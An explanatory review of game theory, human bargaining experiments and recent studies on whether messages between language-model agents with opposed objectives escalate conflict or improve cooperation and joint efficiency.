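# Whether messages escalate bargaining between AI agents with opposed objectives

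## What messages can change when interests conflict

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read the state of a game or task, write messages and choose actions. Agents that deal with each other often have opposed objectives, meaning that outcomes ranked high by one agent's payoffs or instructions tend to be ranked low by the other's. For example, one may be buying what the other is selling, or both may draw on the same budget. The agents can usually write to each other before they act. Their messages may help them settle, or may carry rising demands and threats that leave both worse off than if they had not communicated. Researchers test this by having agents play games with and without a message channel, and by varying how far the agents' interests conflict. Psychologists tested people similarly decades earlier, most famously in the trucking game, where two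 players have to share a one-lane road.

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of the model Gemma3-12B bargain over road space, one for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers. In each round, both agents claim a share of the road and send a message. They have a deal if their claims add up to no more than the whole road. If they have no deal after five rounds, a fixed rule divides the road in proportion to the traffic on each side. Each round of delay takes 10% off the value of an agent's share, so half the road is worth 0.5 in the first round but only about 0.33 if the agents never reach a deal.

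Some agents had instructions to get as much road as possible for their own side, others to consider the needs of both. Of 1,080 negotiations, 330 broke down. In all 330, at least once, an agent sent a pushy or dismissive message and the other agent responded by raising its claim. The same sequence occurred in only 2.7% of the negotiations that ended in a deal. Zhou and colleagues call this link an association and say it does not establish that the hostile messages caused the breakdowns. Explaining what would establish a cause requires a few definitions and a little game theory.

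### Escalation and its look-alikes

The two agents on the road are playing a mixed-motive game, since both benefit from settling quickly but each wants the larger share. According to the Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2005), Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that almost all decisions involving several people mix shared and conflicting interests. Games of pure conflict, such as chess, are the exception. A negotiation is mixed-motive if both sides would lose from a breakdown, even when they are rude to each other.

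The agents' messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't bind anyone or change the payoffs. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for instance, each agent repeatedly chooses between attacking and doing nothing. An agent can publicly pledge restraint and then attack, and the rules of the game don't punish it for lying.

The psychologist Dean Pruitt gives the usual definition of escalation in *Social Conflict* (2007). A party to a conflict escalates when it turns to heavier tactics than before, such as making demands instead of requests, or threats instead of angry remarks. Often each side escalates in response to the other, which Pruitt calls a conflict spiral. In bargaining between agents, escalation is a rise in demands, threats or harmful actions in response to what the other side said or did.

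A seller who opens with a very high price and never moves is therefore bargaining hard and not escalating. Pruitt defends a moderate amount of contention because it keeps people from agreeing too early and lets each side insist on what it cares about until they find a real compromise. Blunt words can also accompany concessions. In the road experiment, agents that received a pushy message lowered their claims more often in negotiations that ended well than in those that failed.

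Bargaining can also break down without escalation. Two agents that each politely claim 60% of the road for five rounds will end without a deal, even though neither has raised its demand.

Miscoordination can be mistaken for conflict. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents exchange messages and then buy materials from a common pool. If together they order more than the pool holds, both get nothing. This happened in 6.9% of rounds even when the two agents' best plans were fully compatible. Those agents had nothing to fight over but failed to settle on plans that fit together, so counting every failed round as a conflict would overstate how often agents conflict.

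### Two games from four numbers

Two small games illustrate most of the theory on promises. In each game, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) built both games from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, changing only which outcome earns which payoff. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

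The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stag Hunt:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that promises to cooperate has no incentive to keep its word. Suppose one agent sends the message "I will cooperate". If the receiver believes it and cooperates, the sender gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the receiver defects, the sender gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for the sender either way (game theorists call such a choice dominant). The receiver also does best by defecting, even if it believes the promise.

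In the Stag Hunt the same sentence works differently, because a sender who expects the other agent to cooperate gets 5 by keeping its word and only 3 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call such a message self-committing because the sender has a reason to carry it out if the receiver believes it. Cooperation can still fail if an agent doubts that the other will cooperate. An agent that puts the probability of the other's cooperation at *p* expects 5*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting, so it should cooperate when *p* is above one third, and a message only has to raise *p* past that point.

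The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate gives the receiver no information in a Stag Hunt. A player who has decided to defect gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so it also wants the other to cooperate and would also write "I will cooperate". Honest and dishonest senders would therefore send the same message. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing but not self-signalling, since the sender wants the receiver to believe it whether or not it is true. They accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway.

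Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play Stag Hunts in which one player could first send a written statement of intent. Pairs reached the cooperative outcome 86% of the time with the statement and between 13% and 21% of the time without it, depending on the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same written statements, 79% of senders announced cooperation but only 12% of those cooperated, so a habit of keeping their word doesn't explain the Stag Hunt result. When the Stag Hunt sender had to choose a move before writing the message, behaviour came much closer to Aumann's prediction that such messages wouldn't help.

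Some evidence still supports Aumann's point. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found agreements fragile in games where each player strictly prefers that the other make one particular move. Charness reports that in their experiment, players who had both announced cooperation then cooperated only 50% of the time. The figure was 96% in a similar game where a defector earned the same whatever the other player did, and so had no motive to mislead.

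The payoffs also matter. In Charness's Stag Hunts, cooperating made sense only if a player was at least 67% to 88% sure that the other would cooperate, depending on the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is only 33%, so many agents might cooperate without any messages.

The analysis so far covers a single round. If the game repeats, an agent can write "I will cooperate for as long as you do", and whoever cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, steady cooperation is worth at least as much as a single betrayal followed by mutual defection whenever the chance of another round is one half or more. A promise kept in a long Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't contradict the theory. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because an agent planning to cheat in the first round would also want the other to accept it.

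### When cheap talk can inform

Agents often write about what they know as well as what they intend, such as how much they need the road or how little they would settle for. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of such messages. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's report, and both know that the sender would like the receiver to believe a somewhat exaggerated version of the truth. The paper shows that this incentive to exaggerate need not make reports worthless, because the receiver can still learn something from a vague report when a precise one wouldn't be credible.

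Messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Suppose the sender knows a number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver's guess to be 0.1 too high. The receiver can't believe an exact report, because the sender would always add a bit. But the sender can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then guesses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. A sender with a smaller number prefers the low guess, and a sender with a larger one prefers the high guess. If the sender instead wants the guess to be 0.25 too high, the receiver can't believe even this rough report.

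Farrell and Rabin argued, against two popular views, that cheap talk can be worth something even though anyone can lie, and that it does not reliably lead to an efficient outcome. Cheap talk does not directly affect payoffs, but listeners respond to it, and their responses do. Treating messages as noise, which theorists call babbling, is always consistent with rational play by both sides, but people who share a language seldom do it. They start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Only experiments can settle whether a language model agent also considers the speaker's motive.

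Their most useful example for bargaining is of two people who would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each announces a plan to go to their own favourite. Both announcements are sincere, and each would work if the other person gave way, but together they don't settle where to go. More talk can use up much of the gain from agreeing, and a rigid custom about who decides may serve the two better than discussion. Either of them can stop the losses by saying "you choose". So messages can work poorly between reasonable players, even without threats or deceit, because there are two good agreements to argue over.

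In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that when such a game includes cheap talk, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling, where messages carry no information. This rules out both useful reassurance and effective threats, so rational agents in total conflict should be indifferent to whether they can communicate.

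### Payoffs, instructions and framing

Experimenters can set two agents against each other in three ways, and findings from one don't necessarily apply to the others. The first is to change the payoffs, as in moving from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Another is to leave the payoffs alone and instruct the agents. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) each agent is either cooperative or selfish, does not know which the other is, and plays both with and without messages. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) the pairs consist of two cooperative agents, two selfish ones or one of each. A simple formula shows what such an instruction might do:

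objective = own payoff − *w* × the other's payoff

An agent with *w* = 0 tries to get the most for itself, regardless of how the other player does. An agent with a positive *w* is competitive, meaning it tries to do better than the other player, and at *w* = 1 it considers only the margin between them.

When *w* = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each agent and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0. A lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets −5. The two payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, so the game is zero-sum and no outcome is better than another for both agents.

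The Stag Hunt changes more, because its players could previously reach a good agreement. The payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 5 to 0, while defecting against a cooperator yields 3. Against a defector, cooperating yields −3 and defecting yields 0. Defection is now dominant, so a promise to cooperate is no more credible than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Defection becomes dominant in this Stag Hunt once *w* exceeds 0.4, which is short of full rivalry. Below that, an agent should cooperate only if it puts the probability that the other will cooperate above (1 + 2*w*) / (3(1 − *w*)), which is 33% at *w* = 0 and 58% at *w* = 0.2. A reassuring message that would persuade two agents indifferent to each other's payoffs to cooperate may therefore not persuade two mildly competitive ones.

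The instructions in actual experiments are rarely this exact. An agent told to be selfish has *w* = 0 if the instruction is taken literally, and in the Stag Hunt it should cooperate with a partner it trusts. If it defects, it may have read "selfish" as "competitive". If a cooperative instruction makes an agent value the other's payoff as much as its own (*w* = −1), cooperation is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so adding a message channel can hardly improve the results of two such agents.

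The remaining way messages can affect bargaining is through framing, the words that describe a game as distinct from its payoffs. Lorè and colleagues presented each of their games in neutral terms and also as a matter of business, the environment, social life, a team or international relations. The payoffs stayed the same, so a strictly rational player would ignore the description. A language model agent might instead treat the other side as a rival because the description includes rivals. Calling an agent "aggressive" probably has two effects, since the word may change the agent's objective and also frame the whole situation.

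### Comparing talk with silence

Every pair in the road experiment could send messages, so nobody knows what the same agents would have done without them. Two agents told to grab as much road as possible might raise their claims just as fast if they couldn't write to each other. Their objectives could cause both the hostile messages and the breakdown, even if the messages themselves had no effect.

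Some of the contrast is built into the measure. An agent can only raise a claim it has already made, so a deal struck in the first round can never show the hostile pattern, whereas a breakdown always runs for five full rounds in which the pattern can appear. Rising claims also keep the two agents' claims from fitting on one road. A transcript full of threats is good evidence that the agents were in conflict, but poor evidence about what started the conflict or made it worse.

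The remedy is a silent control, which is the same game with the same objectives but no message channel. Researchers then have to measure something that exists in both versions, such as claims, attacks, breakdowns or joint efficiency. They can't compare threat counts, because agents without a channel can't make threats. Joint efficiency is what both agents earned together divided by the most they could have earned together. Mutual defection in the Stag Hunt above has a joint efficiency of 2/10, or 20%.

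One comparison under conflict is still not enough to blame the conflict. Messages might disrupt agents that agree about everything, for instance by confusing them. The test therefore needs four cells, talk and silence under aligned objectives and talk and silence under opposed ones. With *Y* standing for joint efficiency, the difference of differences is:

*D* = [*Y*(opposed, talk) − *Y*(opposed, silent)] − [*Y*(aligned, talk) − *Y*(aligned, silent)]

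The first bracket is the effect of messages on agents with opposed objectives, and a negative value means messages made things worse for them. *D* is the part of that effect that comes from the opposition. Both numbers are needed because *D* can be negative even when messages help opposed agents. For example, if messages add 30 points for aligned agents and 10 for opposed ones, *D* is −20.

The purchasing experiment by Yao and colleagues covers all four cells. They varied the conflict by changing the payoffs, and measured it with a compatibility ratio, which is the most a pair could earn together divided by the sum of what each could earn alone. The ratio ranged from 1, where the pair's best plans were fully compatible, down to 0.5.

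| Joint efficiency | Silent | Talk | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible goals | 56.8% | 87.2% | 30.4 points |
| Conflicting goals | 18.0% | 63.2% | 45.2 points |

*D* is 45.2 − 30.4, or +14.8 points. Messages helped in both rows and helped more under conflict, which is the opposite of what the escalation hypothesis implies. But the compatible pairs had less room to improve. Messages closed about 70% of the gap to full efficiency for them and about 55% for the conflicting pairs, so by that measure messages helped the compatible pairs more. The agents were trying to earn points for themselves and had no instructions to beat each other, so the result doesn't show how messages affect competitive agents.

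A control without messages also has to prevent every agent from sending them. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a four-player game of conquest with private, non-binding negotiations and barred one agent from negotiating. That agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Negotiating clearly helped the individual player, but only one player can win each game, so the drop doesn't show whether negotiation made the game as a whole more or less destructive.

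Any extra text given to a language model can shift its choices, which is mostly not a problem with human subjects. Lorè and colleagues tested for this by replacing real messages with unrelated text. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, a real message from the partner cut the expected rate of switching between cooperation and defection by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text alone cut it by 7.4. When they presented the unrelated text as the partner's message, switching rose by 8.2 points. A difference in behavior with and without messages can therefore come partly from what the other agent wrote and partly from the presence of extra text.

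## What human experiments found about talk between opponents

The expectation that opponents make matters worse by talking owes much to Morton Deutsch, a psychologist who ran his best-known experiments at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In his theory, competition leads to bad communication. According to *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, a summary of his work, people who compete communicate poorly, become suspicious, focus on their conflicting interests, and resort to coercion, threats and deception. Those who cooperate notice what they have in common and tend to be open and helpful.

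Deutsch also proposed a "crude law of social relations", which holds that the behaviour typical of a relationship also tends to bring that relationship about. Threats, for example, are typical of competition and also tend to cause it. On this view, a message channel could make a negotiation more cooperative or more competitive, depending on what the two sides want when they start.

### Changing the motive but not the payoffs

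In *Trust and suspicion*, Deutsch (1958) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma under one of three instructions. Cooperative players were told to care about the other player's winnings as well as their own, individualistic players only about their own, and competitive players about doing better than the other. Only some pairs could communicate.

According to FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, Deutsch expected cooperative players to trust each other and competitive players not to. He thought individualistic players could come to trust each other, but only if each knew how the other was going to play. The results fitted these hypotheses, and 89% of the players given cooperative instructions cooperated.

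Deutsch's prediction for competitive players follows from the payoffs, because their game is zero-sum, but his prediction for individualistic players doesn't, because in a single round they do better by defecting whatever the other player does. An individualistic player who cooperates on learning that the other will cooperate must be thinking of later rounds, or must dislike betraying someone who has trusted them. Deutsch therefore assumed that ordinary self-interested people are more open to reassurance than the payoffs alone would suggest.

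FORRT points out that Deutsch gave the instructions verbally and reported no check that players had adopted the motive he assigned them. Some of the "individualistic" players may have been trying to win. Experiments that instruct language model agents to be selfish or competitive have the same problem, but a simple test could detect it. The experimenter could offer the agent a choice between 5 points for each side, and 4 for itself with 1 for the other. An agent that chooses the second option gives up a point to get ahead, which it prefers only if *w*, the weight on the other's payoff in the formula above, is greater than 0.25.

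### A one-lane road with gates

Deutsch and Robert Krauss next varied what the players could do to each other. *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes their 1960 experiment, the original trucking game. Women played in pairs, one running a trucking company called Acme and the other a company called Bolt, and each started with $4. A delivery earned 60 cents, less 1 cent for every second the trip took. Both companies' fastest routes shared a road too narrow for two trucks to pass, so if they met, one eventually had to back up. Each company also had a long winding road to itself, but a trip that way lost 10 cents, which implies that it took about 70 seconds.

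The players could easily solve the game by taking turns going first. Suppose a clear run on the main road takes 35 seconds and the second truck has to wait 15 seconds for the first. The first then earns 25 cents and the second 10, so players who take turns average 17.5 cents a trip. Going first earns a player 15 cents more than going second, which gives both a reason to compete for it. But every second the trucks spend blocking each other costs each company a cent, so an 18-second standoff wipes out their joint profit of 35 cents.

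Some pairs had no gates. In others, only Acme had a gate on the main road. Acme could shut the gate when Bolt tried to come through, force Bolt to back up, then reopen it and drive on. In a third group, both companies had gates.

Players without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average both made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both companies did worse, although Acme lost less than Bolt. Giving Bolt a gate to defend itself made both do worse still, because they got stuck in standoffs almost immediately.

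In a later chapter, *Communication and Conflict*, Krauss and Morsella suggest why. Once the players could obstruct each other, they stopped trying to solve a simple coordination problem together and started looking for ways to beat each other. In the formula, the gates raised *w*. Each second of standoff costs both companies a cent, so it changes a player's objective by −1 + *w*. A player who cares only about their own earnings loses a full cent, but one who cares only about the margin loses nothing and can wait at a closed gate indefinitely.

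### Letting the truckers talk

The players in the 1960 experiment couldn't speak to each other. Deutsch and Krauss (1962), in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, repeated it with headphones that let them talk. *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) reports that the headphones made no significant difference to what the players earned. Pairs who talked more did not earn more.

*The Face of Bargaining* addresses the possibility that people who were allowed to talk chose not to. It compares optional with compulsory communication in a two-person bargaining game with the same three threat conditions. Players who were free to communicate did no better than players who couldn't. Compulsory communication improved results when only one player could threaten the other, but not when both could or when neither could.

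The paper explains its findings partly by the players' need to save face. A player who gives way just after the other has shut a gate looks weak, even if giving way is profitable. Talking doesn't remove that embarrassment and may add to it, since a refusal spoken aloud is harder to take back. This plausibly explains the results for the two-gate pairs, though the payoffs alone can't confirm it.

These results give little support to the idea that messages escalate bargaining. If optional talk added nothing with no gates, one gate or two, then the difference of differences *D* was about zero. Talk failed to calm the conflict, but that does not show that it made the conflict worse. The evidence of harm is more limited. Krauss and Morsella recall that in a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Deutsch, a channel for talking did not materially improve matters and in some cases made them worse.

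An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Some pairs may have used the headphones to agree on turns while others used them to threaten each other. Krauss and Morsella take roughly this view, calling communication a "neutral instrument" that can convey unreasonable offers as easily as acceptable ones, and can worsen a tense situation or calm it.

Krauss and Morsella also describe ways that talk between opponents goes wrong without anyone intending it. A listener has to guess at whatever is unclear in a message, and a hostile listener is likely to guess something hostile. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a British diplomat, in the usual translation, "We will bury you". Krauss and Morsella argue that in context this meant communism would outlive capitalism and attend its funeral, but many Americans took it as a threat of annihilation. People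 also tend to attribute an opponent's bad behaviour to character ("Smith is aggressive") and to describe good behaviour as a single event, so a friendly gesture counts for little.

Clearing up misunderstandings has limits as well. Two sides can understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things.

### Objections to the trucking game

The players' money was imaginary, so with nothing to gain, they may have tried to win just to liven up a dull task. If so, the experiment measured how people behave in a contest. Messé (1971) found some support for this worry in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People who had signed up to earn money cooperated more than those who had signed up for research credit, and people with clearer instructions also cooperated more. The size of the reward had no significant effect. Messé concluded that earlier studies, which tended to find little cooperation,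 were not valid models of real conflict.

Deutsch and Krauss can partly answer this objection. The stakes were equally imaginary with and without gates, so they can't alone explain why gates did damage. Imaginary stakes might still explain why the damage was so large, if gates mainly tempt people who are playing to win. The objection is stronger against the finding about talk, because talk can help people make money only if they want to make money.

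A second problem is that Deutsch and Krauss called the gates threats, although shutting a gate is an action rather than a warning of one. Shutting a gate also benefits the player who does it, because it clears the road for them. The experiment therefore shows that people do worse when they can benefit from blocking each other, but it doesn't show that they do worse when they can *say* threatening things. Testing that would require separating threats from the ability to block, for example by letting players threaten to use gates they don't have, or giving them gates but no way to warn each other.

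Later work also suggests that the conflict can fade with practice. *Resource Dilemma Games*, citing Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) and Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), notes that in many cases players learned to handle the gates and earned more as the game went on. A short experiment would record the conflict but end before this improvement.

### Talk in social dilemmas

A much larger body of research suggests instead that communication increases cooperation. These experiments use social dilemmas, in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-person case. David Sally's 1995 review of 35 years of these experiments found that communication significantly raised cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found an average of *d* = 1.01.

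The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A *d* of 1.01 is very large for psychology. If cooperation follows a bell curve, it means that the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't.

The effect of communication on cooperation depends heavily on the medium. In Balliet's analysis, face-to-face discussion had an effect size of 1.21, while written messages had one of only 0.46, which means the average person with messages cooperated more than about 68% of those without. The effect was also weaker in small groups than in large ones. Language model agents usually write to each other, often in pairs, so the comparable human effect is probably closer to 0.46 than to the overall 1.01.

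Jin, Spadaro and Balliet reviewed six decades of experiments in *Institutions and cooperation* (2025), comparing 2,340 average cooperation levels across studies and 909 effects within studies. Of the nine features they examined, communication and sanctions (rewarding or punishing what others do) raised cooperation most. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, but this finding is about cooperation in general and doesn't show whether talk helps less when interests conflict more.

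The power to harm may help cooperation when people use it to penalize bad choices, but damage it when they use it to take what both sides want. This is probably why sanctions helped, while giving people a way to hurt each other in the trucking game made outcomes much worse. A sanction in a social dilemma usually follows a choice and gives people a reason to choose better next time. In the trucking game, a player could shut a gate on someone who had done nothing wrong and get the road.

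He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found in *The Sources of the Communication Gap* that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74% of that, or about 41 points, to people judging whether their partner was the cooperative sort and acting accordingly. A written sentence gives a partner far less to judge by, which fits both the smaller effect of written messages and the result of Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single written promise to cooperate was usually false.

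Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, review earlier studies in which group discussion sharply reduced defection, largely because it led people to make commitments that they kept. They also report that talking before play raised cooperation by 53 percentage points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024).

The payoffs in that game make the increase less surprising. Mutual cooperation paid 30 a round and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Compare two simple plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Leaving aside that players sometimes got wrong information about the other's move, the expected totals for the player choosing the row are:

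| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

This game is a Stag Hunt, and cooperating is the better choice for any player who thinks their partner is more than about 27% likely to cooperate, so a believable message is enough to change a player's decision. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) found that pairs of students playing a Stag Hunt got better at reaching the best outcome over time, but only if they could communicate.

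Dvorak and Fehrler found further gains when players could talk before every round, because they could return to agreements they had left incomplete. When players also had the most accurate information about each other's moves, all of them used lenient and forgiving strategies, meaning they didn't retaliate at the first bad move or keep retaliating forever. Regular talk thus went along with restraint rather than escalation.

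### A hypothesis for language model agents

The two sets of studies conflict less than they seem to. In the social dilemmas, talk helped people who mostly wanted to earn something and had an obvious good outcome to propose. In the trucking game, talk did not help people who could block each other and may have cared more about winning than about imaginary money. The two most likely reasons for talk to stop working are therefore competitive motives and profitable ways to do harm. The trucking game combined the two, but experimenters can vary them separately with language model agents.

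Let *G* be joint efficiency with messages minus joint efficiency in the silent control, measured in the game's original payoffs. The human results suggest these values:

| | No profitable way to harm the other | A profitable way to harm the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the most for itself (*w* = 0)** | *G* clearly positive | *G* near zero |
| **Wants to beat the other (*w* near 1)** | *G* small | *G* near zero or negative |

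The top row has the most evidence, although nobody can be sure that the truckers belong there. The bottom row is largely extrapolated from Deutsch's theory. The escalation hypothesis is the stronger claim that *G* is negative somewhere in the table, most likely at the bottom right, and that it falls because agents respond to hostile messages by raising their demands or doing more harm. If *G* only shrinks to zero, messages neither help opponents nor escalate the bargaining.

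## Short messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and public-goods games

The simplest way to test whether messages escalate a conflict is to let each agent send one short message and then pick one of a few actions. The agents can't haggle, and most of them can hurt each other only by refusing to cooperate. If messages do harm in these games, the agents should cooperate less than they do without messages.

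### One word before a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a three-round Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own score, so the same outcome was best for all four, and they only had to trust each other to hunt the stag.

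Hunting the stag takes more trust in the four-player game than in the two-player game. It has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three other players will hunt the stag too. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

The four players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, none of them ever hunted the stag. In another version, each agent broadcast one word before choosing. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action.

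Madmoun and Lahlou's published abstract gives a cooperation rate of 48.3% with messages, but the other figure in circulation, 96.7%, is almost certainly right. The study's main results also give a rate of 50.0% with messages for games between two pairs of models, each pair from one family. Yet those agents earned 30 points each over three rounds, with no variation, which was possible only if all four hunted the stag every time. The true rate was therefore 100%, as the paper's appendix reports. The 50.0% is half the true rate, just as 48.3% is half of 96.7%. Each round with messages contains two moves, a word and a choice, so the count probably treated every word as a failure to cooperate.

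### Steadier play in four games

Lorè and colleagues tested a wider range of conflicts. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and paired each with a copy of itself for ten rounds, without telling the agents how many rounds there would be. In half the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every choice.

The agents' interests conflicted only through the payoffs. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the agents played Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, each agent would rather leave the work to the other, but both get the worst outcome if neither does it. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other does. Four models, four games and six framings made 96 combinations. Each had 100 pairs with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

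The main measure was the switching rate, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changed its choice from the previous round. Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. The rate fell in 81 of the 96 combinations, and 71 of those reductions were statistically significant.

The switching rate without messages is oddly high. An agent that tossed a coin every round would switch half the time, and one with any other fixed odds would switch less, so a rate above 50% means that agents were systematically alternating. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents switched at every opportunity, even in Harmony, where defecting never raises an agent's payoff. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce this pattern, but they didn't test for it.

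Steadier play isn't necessarily more cooperative. An agent that defects ten times in a row has a switching rate of zero, the same as an agent that cooperates ten times in a row. The agents' actual choices and earnings show which of the two happened:

| Game | Both cooperate, silent | Both cooperate, talk | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 77.8% | 91.3% |
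| Snowdrift | 48.3% | 75.3% | 74.9% | 93.6% |
| Stag Hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 67.6% | 87.3% |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 67.9% | 88.6% |

Messages raised joint efficiency by 13.5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 20.7 in Harmony, so the difference of differences *D* between these games is about −7 points. The same change in behaviour moves efficiency less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection still earns a third of the maximum there but nothing in Harmony. The negative *D* therefore doesn't necessarily mean that conflict made messages less helpful. Mutual cooperation rose slightly more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by 30 points compared with 26 in Harmony.

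Most of the benefit went to the two small models that had been alternating, so much of the average gain came from messages breaking that unusual habit. Messages helped agents that already played fairly steadily only a little or not at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised Qwen's average payoff from 1.98 to 2.87 a round, but Gemma's only from 2.58 to 2.72 and Falcon's from 2.61 to 2.74. In the Stag Hunt, Falcon's payoff hardly changed.

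Messages significantly increased switching in five combinations: Falcon in Snowdrift and Harmony with a social framing, Gemma in the Stag Hunt and Harmony with a social framing, and Gemma in the Stag Hunt with a team framing. None of these was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and none had the international-relations framing, where one would most expect messages to increase rivalry. An earlier paper, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), also found that messages made play more stable, though the framing still influenced which choice the agents settled on.

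### Why messages steady an agent

In one of three follow-up experiments, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. Deleting it made almost no difference to Granite, even though a message channel had cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points. The build-up of earlier messages, or what Granite itself had written, may have made it switch less.

Another experiment varied both the partner's last move and its current message, which stated an intention either to seek a mutually beneficial outcome or to get the highest possible score for the sender. The selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than the friendly one did after the partner had cooperated, but 24.3 points less likely after the partner had defected.

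In the last experiment, the researchers examined the internal activity of two of the models during the Prisoner's Dilemma. Friendly and selfish messages produce different patterns of activity, and each time the model chose an action, the researchers removed the component that separates those patterns. When they did this in one of Qwen's late layers, its switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. The model still chose confidently each round but went back to alternating. This shows that play depends on the component, but the researchers did not test removing a random component, which might have had a similar effect.

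### Public and private promises

In a public-goods game, agents decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.6.

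Each token put in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to each of the five agents, so the contributor loses 0.68 tokens and the group as a whole gains 0.6. An agent earns 32 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes, so the game is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts told agents to maximise their own earnings and didn't ask them to beat anyone.

Each group had five copies of one model. The researchers tested six models with four kinds of channel and planned five games for each combination, or 120 in total. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

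| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| **Average** | 5.9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| **Joint efficiency** | 74% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

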